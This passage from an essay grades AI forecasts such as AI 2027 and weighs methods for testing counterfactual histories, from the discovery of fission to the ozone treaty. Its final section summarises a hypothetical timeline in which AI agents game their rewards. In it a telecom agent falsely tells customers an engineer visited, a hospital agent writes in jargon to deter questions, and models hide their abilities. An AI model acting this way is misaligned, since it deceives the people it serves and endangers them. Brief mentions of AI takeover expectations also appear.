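Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which had grown nearly as fast as predicted. The mean of all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred to average by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker guide than the other measures to how soon AI would become superhuman. That choice is reasonable, and it made their scenario look less accurate.

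The grade for METR's time horizon depends heavily on the baseline. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they published in 2025, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the scenario because readers saw the faulty graph, though the higher one is a better guide to whether the model works.

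Uplift received the worst grade. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, the authors explained that this was more because they had lowered their estimate of where uplift started than because it had grown slowly. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. Afterwards they estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the beginning of the year.

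The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, including agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. They admit that some of these were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025. Others were hard to grade. The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently". The authors counted this as a success, but one reader had taken it to mean every day or week and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. Another passage predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The authors list xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 as a possible counterexample, but say it is unclear how much it counts because users had partly provoked it.

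*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outside reader a few months earlier, was more generous. It found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the delay "weeks, not months". But the scenario was only about five months old in August, so five months of predicted progress had taken six months. That is 83% of the predicted pace, and at that rate the delay would grow to about half a year by the end of 2027.

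The authors used the same arithmetic to revise their forecast. In the scenario, takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then pushed the range back to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power to slow.

### The grade changes during 2026

Progress sped up instead. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had moved their forecasts earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, they estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

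Some of that increase came from a change in what they graded. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. The benchmark predictions had been badly wrong and the computing predictions mostly right, so leaving them out did not obviously favour the authors. But because of the change, we can't tell how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress.

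The authors thought the scenario's chapter on early 2026, in which AI takes over coding, had been very accurate. The next chapter, in which China makes AI a national priority, had not come true. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. They suggested they might have chosen the wrong survey question, since AI seemed more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters can often find a measure on which a failed prediction would have succeeded.

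Using estimates from METR's November report on the speedup at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. That put the speedup five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. All of the authors now thought that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

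Progress has not kept up with *AI 2027* on every measure. A run of the authors' model that matched the scenario's pace had implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete programming tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time. In November, METR reported a figure of 27 hours for public models, which is well short of that even though it only required a 50% success rate. The estimate behind the scenario's good grade is also rough, because METR gave a wide range for the speedup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting to the METR report, and that others were catching up on evidence they should have noticed months before.

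During 2025 the team moved its forecasts later, and throughout 2026 it moved them earlier. These changes may make the team look unreliable, but they are on record with dates, so nobody will have to rely on the team's memory of what it used to think. Readers can also see that the 65% figure from February was a poor guide to the rest of the year.

### The scorecard of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected the US government to take charge of building it and urged companies to guard their research secrets from China. A scorecard two years later covered eight of his main predictions:

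| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and training efficiency each grow about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment rises towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his figures |
| Open models fade, so American secrets give a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
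| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The one clear failure matters more than its share of the table suggests. When Aschenbrenner advised locking down the laboratories, he assumed that whoever kept the secrets would keep the lead. By mid-2026 anyone could download Chinese models that were perhaps three to six months behind the best private ones. If rivals can catch up that quickly, secrecy delays them but doesn't provide a lasting advantage.

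A reader of the scorecard objected that the best models were still private and that investors clearly placed a high value on this. The grader agreed that "fading" and "giving no lasting advantage" are different claims, but kept the grade because Aschenbrenner's policies depended on the broader claim. The grader judged each prediction by what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, not by the version easiest to defend afterwards. That is the right standard, but applying it in 2026 still requires imagining how someone would have read the prediction in 2024.

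Three of the essay's four settled predictions were correct, but they are little evidence of whether Aschenbrenner was right about its main claim, on AGI. He extended existing trends in spending and computing power, and they continued. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could have made the same predictions. The more distinctive claims were still open or too early to grade.

### Making takeoff speed testable

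In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano proposed a measurable way to settle the argument about takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He predicted a slow takeoff.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy normally grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. The word "complete" in his definition means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling. This matters because a four-year period that contains a one-year doubling will usually show a doubling too.

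Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build slightly worse AI that is already very useful. Companies try to make AI useful, and things that people deliberately improve tend to improve steadily. Evolution produced a huge leap from chimpanzees to humans, but it was not selecting for the ability to run an economy.

In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have much less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier machines, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also argued that an AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would hardly change how soon people got it, because approval and production cause most of the delay. In his view, a small change in chimpanzee brains was enough to produce minds that could build nuclear plants, which suggests that AI could also make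 a sudden leap across many fields. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

This makes the test lopsided. A four-year doubling would show that Yudkowsky was wrong, but ordinary growth can't show that he is right, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth until the doubling begins. A one-year doubling could settle the matter, but Yudkowsky thinks everyone would be dead by then.

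Yudkowsky and Christiano needed a question that would resolve sooner, so their bet on olympiad gold was useful. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so someone who had thought them equally good guides to AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. The rise Christiano had announced in his probability of a hard takeoff, from 30% to about 50%, moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1. That is a factor of about 2.3, close to the two-to-one ratio between their forecasts.

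But two to one is weak evidence. The gold medal showed that at least one ability could arrive sooner than Christiano expected from the trend, though not that abilities turn into economic effects all at once, which is what the two disagree about most.

Christiano's expectations have since become much more alarming. According to Mowshowitz, he told Patel in November 2026 that very rapid progress was close and that AI might take over within six to twelve months. He also called for a pause. Such an early takeover would almost certainly mean a fast takeoff by the 2018 criterion. After two years of growth at about 3%, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028.

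### Keeping hindsight out of the grades

People grade a scenario after they know what happened, so they tend to give vague predictions credit. After Kokotajlo told Collier that his prediction about propaganda had largely failed, a reader commented that he had been right, but that the influence was less visible than he had described because it worked through flattering chatbots and recommendation systems. Kokotajlo thought the effect might have been as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. A prediction that can come true unnoticed should not get credit until someone has measured the effect.

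One easy test of a scenario's predictions is to write the opposite of each one, shuffle the two versions, and give them to graders who don't know which the author wrote. If the graders accept both "the hype is building" and "the hype is fading" for the same year, neither should count. Graders should also leave out anything that was already true when the author published the scenario.

Continuity is even easier to see afterwards. Yudkowsky guaranteed in 2021 that, however sudden takeoff turned out to be, people would look back at earlier systems as signs that it was coming. Nearly any change looks smooth if we can choose the quantity and the time scale once we know what happened. For example, there was a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but only an hour before the one that could. Christiano's criterion avoids this problem because he fixed both the quantity and the time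 scale in advance, though Yudkowsky thinks he chose the wrong quantity.

Before they publish, authors can settle most other disputed points, including the measure, the data source, the starting value, the deadline and the way they will average the results. *AI 2027*'s grade ranged from 58% to 84% depending only on the averaging method. The treatment of partial successes also affects the grade. The State of AI Report counts 53% of the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions as correct, or 59% if each partial success earns half a point. When authors add new predictions, they can report them separately and keep the old ones in the total.

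Each prediction also needs a probability, since otherwise an author can claim the successes and dismiss the failures as illustrations. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, covers five areas, including mathematics and video games. In each area, it names one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder task that it gives about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Success on all ten would mean that the forecast underestimated AI progress.

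It helps to have someone other than the author grade the predictions, but the grader's choice of which ones to include can decide the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts, the olympiad gold, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Two months later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of progress, and found that nearly everyone except the company leaders had underestimated it. The two results are compatible because the Ledger follows the loudest predictions, and the boldest claims are usually the loudest.

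Graders can also use AI, which has no reputation to protect but does make mistakes. In 2025, the reader who graded *What 2026 looks like* also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's grades differed from the reader's by 0.75 on average, and it graded a prediction about 2030 even though that year had not yet come. In *Hurtling through 2026*, newer models did much of the scoring. Even a perfectly accurate AI grader would still need definitions the author wrote before the events if its training data included the outcomes.

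A scenario's grade is most informative when we compare it with what other people expected at the time. *AI 2027* predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, but so did the median respondent to the AI Digest survey. Its revenue forecast was only slightly too low, while the survey's respondents were much further off. *AI 2027* therefore deserves some credit for foreseeing how much people would pay for AI, and no special blame for a benchmark error that most respondents also made.

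## How counterfactual histories are built and tested

A counterfactual history can't be checked against events the way a dated forecast can. Historians still can't avoid counterfactuals, because any claim that one past event caused another implies something about what would have happened otherwise, even if the writer never mentions it. Some historians write, for example, that a piece of aluminium foil delayed the discovery of nuclear fission, which implies that physicists would probably have discovered it sooner without the foil.

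Counterfactual history is at least two thousand years old. *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 2020, a chapter first published in 1996) quotes the Roman historian Tacitus, who thought Germanicus would have outdone Alexander the Great if he had lived to become emperor. Lebow (2009) argues that counterfactuals can show how contingent the First World War was, and how many of our assumptions about politics depend on its having happened.

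Even so, many historians distrust counterfactuals. An author can pick a convenient turning point and invent what follows, so the result tends to support what the author already believed. Tacitus, for example, admired Germanicus, and no later event could have shown that he overrated him.

### Six criteria and a missed discovery

Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. They use "connecting principles" to mean the general claims that link the changed event to its supposed result.

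| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what is supposed to result |
| Logical consistency | Use connecting principles that fit with each other and with the change |
| Minimal change to known history | Alter as few established facts as possible |
| Agreement with theory | Use principles that fit well-supported theories |
| Agreement with statistics | Use principles that fit well-supported statistical patterns |
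| Testable implications | Work out what else the principles imply, and check it against the real world |

The discovery of fission is a good case to try them on. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium, the heaviest element then known, and believed they had made a heavier one. That September Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover the element rhenium, objected that they hadn't ruled out lighter elements. It was "conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments", she wrote. Some of the uranium nuclei had done that, but nobody realised it until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in their uranium in December 1938. Emilio Segrè, who had worked in Fermi's group, wrote in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that it would have been easy to discover fission in 1935 if any of them had really grasped Noddack's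 point. The counterfactual to test is that one of them did.

A counterfactual history needs a clearly defined cause. "Fission is recognised in 1934" is too vague, because the consequences depend on who recognises it. If Noddack had proved her idea in Berlin, German scientists would have had the news first. If Leo Szilard, who was already worried about atomic weapons, had made the discovery, he might have tried to keep it secret. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) illustrates the problem with breakfast. Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen, but not if the oatmeal was missing because nobody had been shopping. The solution is to choose a cause that changes as little else as possible. A clearer version of the fission example is that Fermi's group takes up Noddack's suggestion late in 1934 and publishes proof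 early in 1935. The result needs to be just as definite, for example that some government starts a serious bomb project before September 1939.

**Logical consistency.** Tetlock and Belkin's example is the economist Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways. One could support this by saying that Americans would have invented the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early should predict railways too. The fission story can fail in the same way. Suppose Fermi listens to Noddack because physicists at the time took unorthodox suggestions seriously. Then the groups in Berlin and Paris, who also knew of her article, should have listened too, which leaves the real delay unexplained. The change needs a more local cause, such as one member of the Rome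 group working out how much energy a splitting nucleus would release.

Virmajoki thinks this criterion is too strict. A colony of bacteria that starts at 1,000 and doubles every hour can't have 8,000 members after two hours, but we can still say that if it did, it would have 16,000 an hour later. Similarly, we can ask what early knowledge of fission would have led to without explaining how anyone got it. This approach is reasonable for a question about consequences, but it gives us no reason to think that an early discovery nearly happened.

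**Minimal change.** Fermi's group put uranium in front of an ionisation chamber, which registers an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through it. They covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles (helium nuclei) it constantly gives off. The foil also blocked the fragments of split nuclei, which would have produced enormous pulses.

Leaving off a piece of foil would have been a very small change, but it may not have been enough for the group to discover fission. Segrè could not say whether they would have understood the pulses, and had heard that physicists in Zurich saw them and blamed the detector. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that nearly everyone believed a neutron could knock nothing heavier than an alpha particle out of a nucleus. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, points out that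 chemists wrongly expected the elements beyond uranium to behave like certain familiar metals, so they mistook pieces of split uranium for new elements. In a reply under the same title, Pearson (2015) doubted that correct chemistry would have made Fermi take Noddack more seriously.

So we have to change at least two things, the foil and somebody's willingness to believe the result. That is still a small change to history, far smaller than giving Napoleon missiles, because Noddack had already published the idea and the chamber was already in the laboratory.

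**Agreement with theory.** We can use modern physics to work out what the chamber would have shown, because uranium behaved the same way in 1934 as it does now. But to judge how physicists would have reacted, we need to use the physics they believed. According to George Gamow's theory of 1928, a neutron was 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split a uranium nucleus in half than to knock out an alpha particle. The calculation assumed that the neutron strikes one small cluster inside the nucleus. Niels Bohr did not propose until 1936 that the whole nucleus shares the neutron's energy, an idea Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used to explain fission two years later. Physicists in 1935 would have had a measurement that their best theory ruled out. They would probably have accepted it eventually, but perhaps more slowly than in 1939, when they accepted fission within weeks.

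Theories of politics give much less guidance. Pearson suggests that fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented the war and let the Nazi regime survive, or might have started it sooner, as each side tried to bomb the other's nuclear sites. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that every school of thought can produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is untroubled by this and would collect them all into a map of possible histories. The map would help people notice possibilities they had missed, but someone would still have to decide which were likely.

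**Agreement with statistics.** *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission* calls the delay abnormally long for a period when discoveries in nuclear physics seemed to come almost daily. That pattern supports the idea that fission could have been discovered earlier. There is much less evidence about what would have happened next. After the real discovery, the first reactor took four years and the bomb about six and a half. If fission had been discovered in early 1935, the same intervals would give a reactor in early 1939 and a bomb in the middle of 1941, but they come from a single case with a wartime budget, which is not enough to establish a statistical pattern.

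The physicist Jeremy Bernstein goes further in *On the Discovery of Fission*, published in Inference, arguing that an earlier discovery by Fermi would have started the race for the bomb in 1934 and that the United States could have lost it. He has a good point about the United States, since its project relied on refugees and Fermi was still in Italy until December 1938. The 1934 date is more doubtful, because even after war broke out in Europe in 1939, the American government spent very little on fission for about two years.

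If Fermi's group could have discovered fission in 1934, it should be possible to detect it with their methods. Franco Baroncelli later repeated their chemical procedure and found that it separated out technetium, a product of uranium fission that nobody had yet discovered in 1934. Frisch's test with an ionisation chamber took less than three weeks from his first discussion with Meitner to a finished paper, and Pearson judges that the test would have been no harder in 1935.

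The story also assumes that someone who heard Noddack's idea would have tested it, and the evidence is against this. Researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris knew of her article but did not test the idea, and neither did Noddack. In 1936, when Strassmann reported signs of barium in uranium, Meitner told him to throw the results in the garbage can. A reader would have needed an unusual reason to pursue the idea. Szilard had one, because he had been searching for a chain reaction, but he never saw the article, which appeared in a journal few physicists read. Pearson says that Szilard "would surely have pursued it". "Surely" is too strong, but Szilard is a much better point of divergence than Fermi, who knew of the suggestion and ignored it.

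Judged by these criteria, a discovery two or three years early is quite plausible, while a bomb project before the war is mostly guesswork.

### How experts judge a near miss

Most of the criteria require someone to judge what is plausible, and experts do this inconsistently. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied how professional observers of world politics think about events that might have gone differently. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably keep the peace has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

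That crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and ended peacefully after 13 days. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to judge how likely some peaceful ending had been on each day, and how likely some more violent ending had been. The first set of judgments gives an inevitability curve like the ones described earlier. The second shows when the experts thought war had become impossible.

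The crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, so each day's two probabilities should add up to 100%. When experts judged all the violent endings together, the totals were only slightly above 100%. Other experts first divided the violent endings into six kinds, according to whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Tetlock and Lebow found that the probabilities these experts gave to the six kinds added up to far more than 100%.

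Suppose an expert gives peace a 70% chance and violence 30%. The expert then considers six violent endings separately, finds a believable route to each, and gives each one 10%. Violence now has 60% and the total is 130%, although the expert has learned nothing new about 1962. Dividing everything by 1.3 makes the total 100% and puts peace at 54%, but we still don't know whether 54% is a better estimate than the original 70%.

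Imagining alternatives in detail weakens the feeling that an outcome was inevitable, which helps counter hindsight bias. But it can also make the alternatives seem much more likely than they were. An author who has spent months inventing a world with an atomic bomb in 1941 is badly placed to judge how likely that world was. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why peace happened and why war did not, then adjusting the answers until they are consistent, though consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

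### Would somebody else have done it?

Many counterfactual histories remove a person and assume that the person's work disappears too. Sometimes somebody else would have done it soon afterwards. Sociologists call it a *multiple discovery* when two or more people independently find the same thing, often at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed nearly 150 such cases by 1922, according to Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*

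In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal case. On this view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because the others stopped after somebody beat them to it. One of Merton's more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry so much about priority, which they wouldn't do unless they thought somebody else was close to the same discovery.

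We can estimate how long a replacement would take. Suppose that after we remove the original discoverer, others would reach the idea at a steady rate of r per year. Divide a year into n short periods, each with a chance r/n that somebody succeeds. The chance that nobody succeeds all year is (1 − r/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−r) as the periods get shorter, where e is about 2.718. Over T years it is:

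Chance that nobody has found it = e^(−rT)

With r = 0.2, the average wait for a replacement is 1/0.2, or five years. The chance that nobody has found the idea is e^(−1), or 37%, after five years and 14% after ten. So even when someone else is nearly certain to find the idea eventually, removing one person can easily cause a delay long enough to matter.

Estimating r is the hard part. The field took about four and a half years to get from Fermi's first uranium experiments to the discovery of fission, which gives a rate of roughly 0.2 successes a year. But one event is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, and this estimate includes the work of Hahn and Strassmann, which we would have to exclude to ask who could have replaced them.

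The rate was probably not steady either. By July 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris had produced a substance from uranium that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum. It was lanthanum, and Segrè thought they would probably have discovered fission if they had identified it. Fission might also have been found through theory. The physicist John Wheeler later wrote of his former student Katharine Way, "Had we followed her lead, we might have thought of fission" (quoted in Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way*, 2025). When the rate changes, we replace rT with the sum of the yearly rates. If r starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 every year, the five-year total is 3, and the chance that nobody has found the idea by then is 5%, compared with 37% if r stays at 0.2. Hahn and Strassmann were probably easy to replace by the end of 1938, even though fission had gone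 unnoticed for years.

### What lists of multiple discoveries can prove

A list of multiple discoveries has the same weakness as a list of failed forecasts, because it leaves out the cases that don't fit. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to get around this by looking at how many discoverers each multiple had. Merton and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, with ever fewer cases at higher numbers. Simonton found that such counts roughly follow the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often an event happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing it:

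P(k discoverers) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

Here μ is the average number of discoverers per idea, and k! means k multiplied by every whole number below it. If k is 0, this becomes e^(−μ), the replacement formula with μ in place of rT. Simonton's data fitted an average of about 0.8, which gives these shares:

| Number of discoverers | Share of ideas within reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 14% |
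| 3 | 4% |
| 4 or more | 1% |

The model predicts 3.75 times as many discoveries with two discoverers as with three, close to the 3.5 that Merton and Barber found. It also suggests that hundreds of multiple discoveries can occur by chance even if nearly half (45%) of the ideas within reach go undiscovered during the period, a very different conclusion from Merton's. But nobody can count undiscovered ideas, so the 45% comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

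Newer evidence suggests that a single average number of discoverers doesn't fit all breakthroughs. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently replaced the same earlier work in later citations. They concluded that breakthroughs are usually multiple discoveries, as Merton argued, but also found more cases with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. Their method treats two papers as the same discovery if they make the same predecessor obsolete, which is a looser standard than having the same idea.

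One natural explanation for the excess is that some ideas are much easier to reach than others. If so, using an average rate makes replacement look too certain. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, which averages 0.2. The chance that nobody has found the idea after five years is 78% in the first case and 17% in the second. The average is 48%, compared with 37% when we know that r is 0.2. Someone who is unsure how hard an idea was to reach should therefore assign a higher probability to a long delay.

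### When the replacements depend on the original

The formula also assumes that removing one person leaves everybody else's chances unchanged. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, emphasises that scientists constantly exchange ideas within a community, so two discoverers who never met may still have depended on the same book or rumour. Because Darwin and Wallace both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population, their double discovery is good evidence that Darwin was replaceable, but not that Malthus was.

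Hahn and Meitner's experiments in Berlin, which led to the discovery of fission, began by confirming what Fermi's group had reported. Because the experiments were partly a response to Fermi, a history without him can't simply keep them on their original dates. If removing someone halves everyone else's rate of discovery from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within five years rises from 37% to 61%.

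Dependence can also make people look less replaceable than they were. Once a scientist publishes, competitors usually drop the problem, so we never learn how close they were. Notebooks, grant applications and letters from before the announcement are better evidence than the number of people who eventually claimed credit. They are also more reliable than later memories, because people who came close have a motive to remember being closer than they were.

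A discoverer can still matter even if someone else would have had the same idea, because that person might have published it later, in another country, or without persuading anyone. Noddack had the right idea four years early, but it had almost no effect.

### The world without the ozone treaty

The strongest counterfactuals come from models that researchers can check against the real world before changing anything in them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit these gases and later stopped most production.

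Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which countries never regulated ozone-destroying gases and production grew by 3% a year. In their model, the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and absorption of radiation affected one another. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole, which is seasonal in the real world, gave way to severe year-round ozone loss at the poles.

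The model also produced a sudden collapse that nobody would predict by extending a trend. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Ozone loss had changed air circulation and cooled that region until the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole could start there too. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

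This counterfactual is far more trustworthy than a story about an early atomic bomb. Scientists have measured the reactions in laboratories, and they can run such a model with actual emissions and compare the result with decades of observations. The same physical and chemical laws govern ozone with or without a treaty. By Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, the change is clear and the principles connecting it to its effects have passed many tests.

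The weakest part of the simulation is its assumption that people would let production grow by 3% a year for 85 years, to about twelve times its starting level. They would see skin cancer rising and the ozone layer disappearing, and would presumably act long before 2065, so the scenario is incongruent in Gloor's terms. Newman and colleagues showed what unlimited production would have done to the atmosphere, not what would have happened if the negotiators in Montreal had failed, since they might have tried again in 1990.

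The treaty was much harder to predict than the chemistry, even for the people who understood the chemistry best. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists behind the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did, but had been "pretty naive about the politics".

No comparable model exists for social movements. Chemists can measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone and use the same number in any year, but nobody has a fixed number for how much one book or speech changes public opinion. The effect depends on what people have already heard and what their friends think, and as Granovetter's imaginary riot showed, replacing one person in a crowd of a hundred can change the result completely. A real movement also happens only once, so researchers can adjust two models to reproduce its history even if the models give opposite answers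 about what would have happened without its founders.

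## AI history without early warnings about risk

Some writers have tried to imagine how AI would have developed without the people who warned early about its risks. They can't simulate this in a computer model, as atmospheric chemists can simulate history without a treaty. David Manheim made a detailed attempt in *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, posted on October 5, 2025. He was answering critics who blame Yudkowsky, or the effective altruists (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), for starting the AI boom they feared.

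### The quiet timeline

In this story, Yudkowsky never speaks to Nick Bostrom, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis or OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never start to worry. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction.

Most of the technical discoveries still happen. Hinton and two students build AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks famous by recognising objects in pictures. Engineers working on translation invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But nobody is aiming at general intelligence, so nobody makes the models much larger. In 2021 cloud companies start to sell "language parroting systems" as another routine service.

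Businesses find the AI systems useful anyway, and by the spring of 2025 the systems are answering customers and writing purchasing emails. The sellers spend little on safety, because collecting people's judgements of the answers is expensive. When something goes wrong, companies fix only that fault. A telecom company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. A hospital's agent writes discharge plans in jargon so that nurses will ask fewer questions. Some patients die before anyone notices, and the hospital responds by requiring a standard template. Governments start to regulate in 2026, responding to each incident separately.

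Serious scaling also begins late. Companies don't train models on the scale of GPT-4 until 2026, more than three years after OpenAI did in reality, but better chips have cut the cost from over a hundred million dollars to a few million. Google, Microsoft and their Chinese competitors pay for this themselves and hardly mention it to investors. By early 2027 they have advanced two model generations, which took OpenAI more than three years. Outsiders think progress has stalled, and nobody realises that the models are hiding some of their abilities. By 2028 AI has nearly caught up with the schedule of *AI 2027*. People now treat safety as urgent, but AI already runs so much of the economy that they are probably too late.

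Manheim concludes that a world without the warnings would not have had more time to solve safety problems, because nobody would have raised them. Somebody would still have discovered that larger models work better. The later that happened, the faster companies could have scaled up, and the less they would have thought about safety. He admits that none of this is evidence, and offers the story as a caution against the default assumption that AI would simply have arrived more slowly without Yudkowsky, which he considers equally fictitious.

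### What readers replied

One reader guessed that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would have looked much like ours by 2025. Different people and companies might have led the field, and AI might have been six to twelve months behind where it was in our world. Fewer people would have worried about doom or worked on *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue what people want.

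The reader's main reason was that thinking machines were already a common idea. Philosophy courses taught it, films showed robots taking over, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were publishing predictions of when computers would match people. Engineers who saw neural networks improving would have tried them on Go and on conversation without anyone's encouragement. Yudkowsky did introduce founders to funders, but many people were looking for such opportunities, so others would have done something similar a little later or a little less well.

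Manheim replied that people who argue this way assume that technology has only one possible path. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had, would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. He gave solar power as an example of a technology that was available but languished for a couple of decades because nobody was excited about it. He also thought that founders matter a great deal, and saw a "tremendous difference" between companies that began with a concern for safety and those that didn't. Without a decade of debate about AI risk, engineers would have responded to each failure by trying to lower the error rate, and would not have asked whether a more capable system might have goals of its own.

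The solar example doesn't help him much. Panels kept getting cheaper during those decades but had to compete with cheap electricity from other sources, whereas companies had obvious uses for better translation and search. His claim about how engineers would have understood their models is stronger. Even *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on whether AI could destroy humanity, described current language models as "merely 'stochastic parrots'", systems that repeat patterns without understanding them. If specialists in AI risk could write that after years of warnings, engineers who had never heard a warning could easily have believed it.

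Another reader suggested how this alternative history might have converged with ours. A company selling AI companions might have rediscovered large language models, because its users wanted a companion that could also write essays or check homework. If some users had then killed themselves, politicians might have asked what values the models had. The reader came to doubt this, since complaints about Meta's chatbots had led to little action.

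### Too many changes at once

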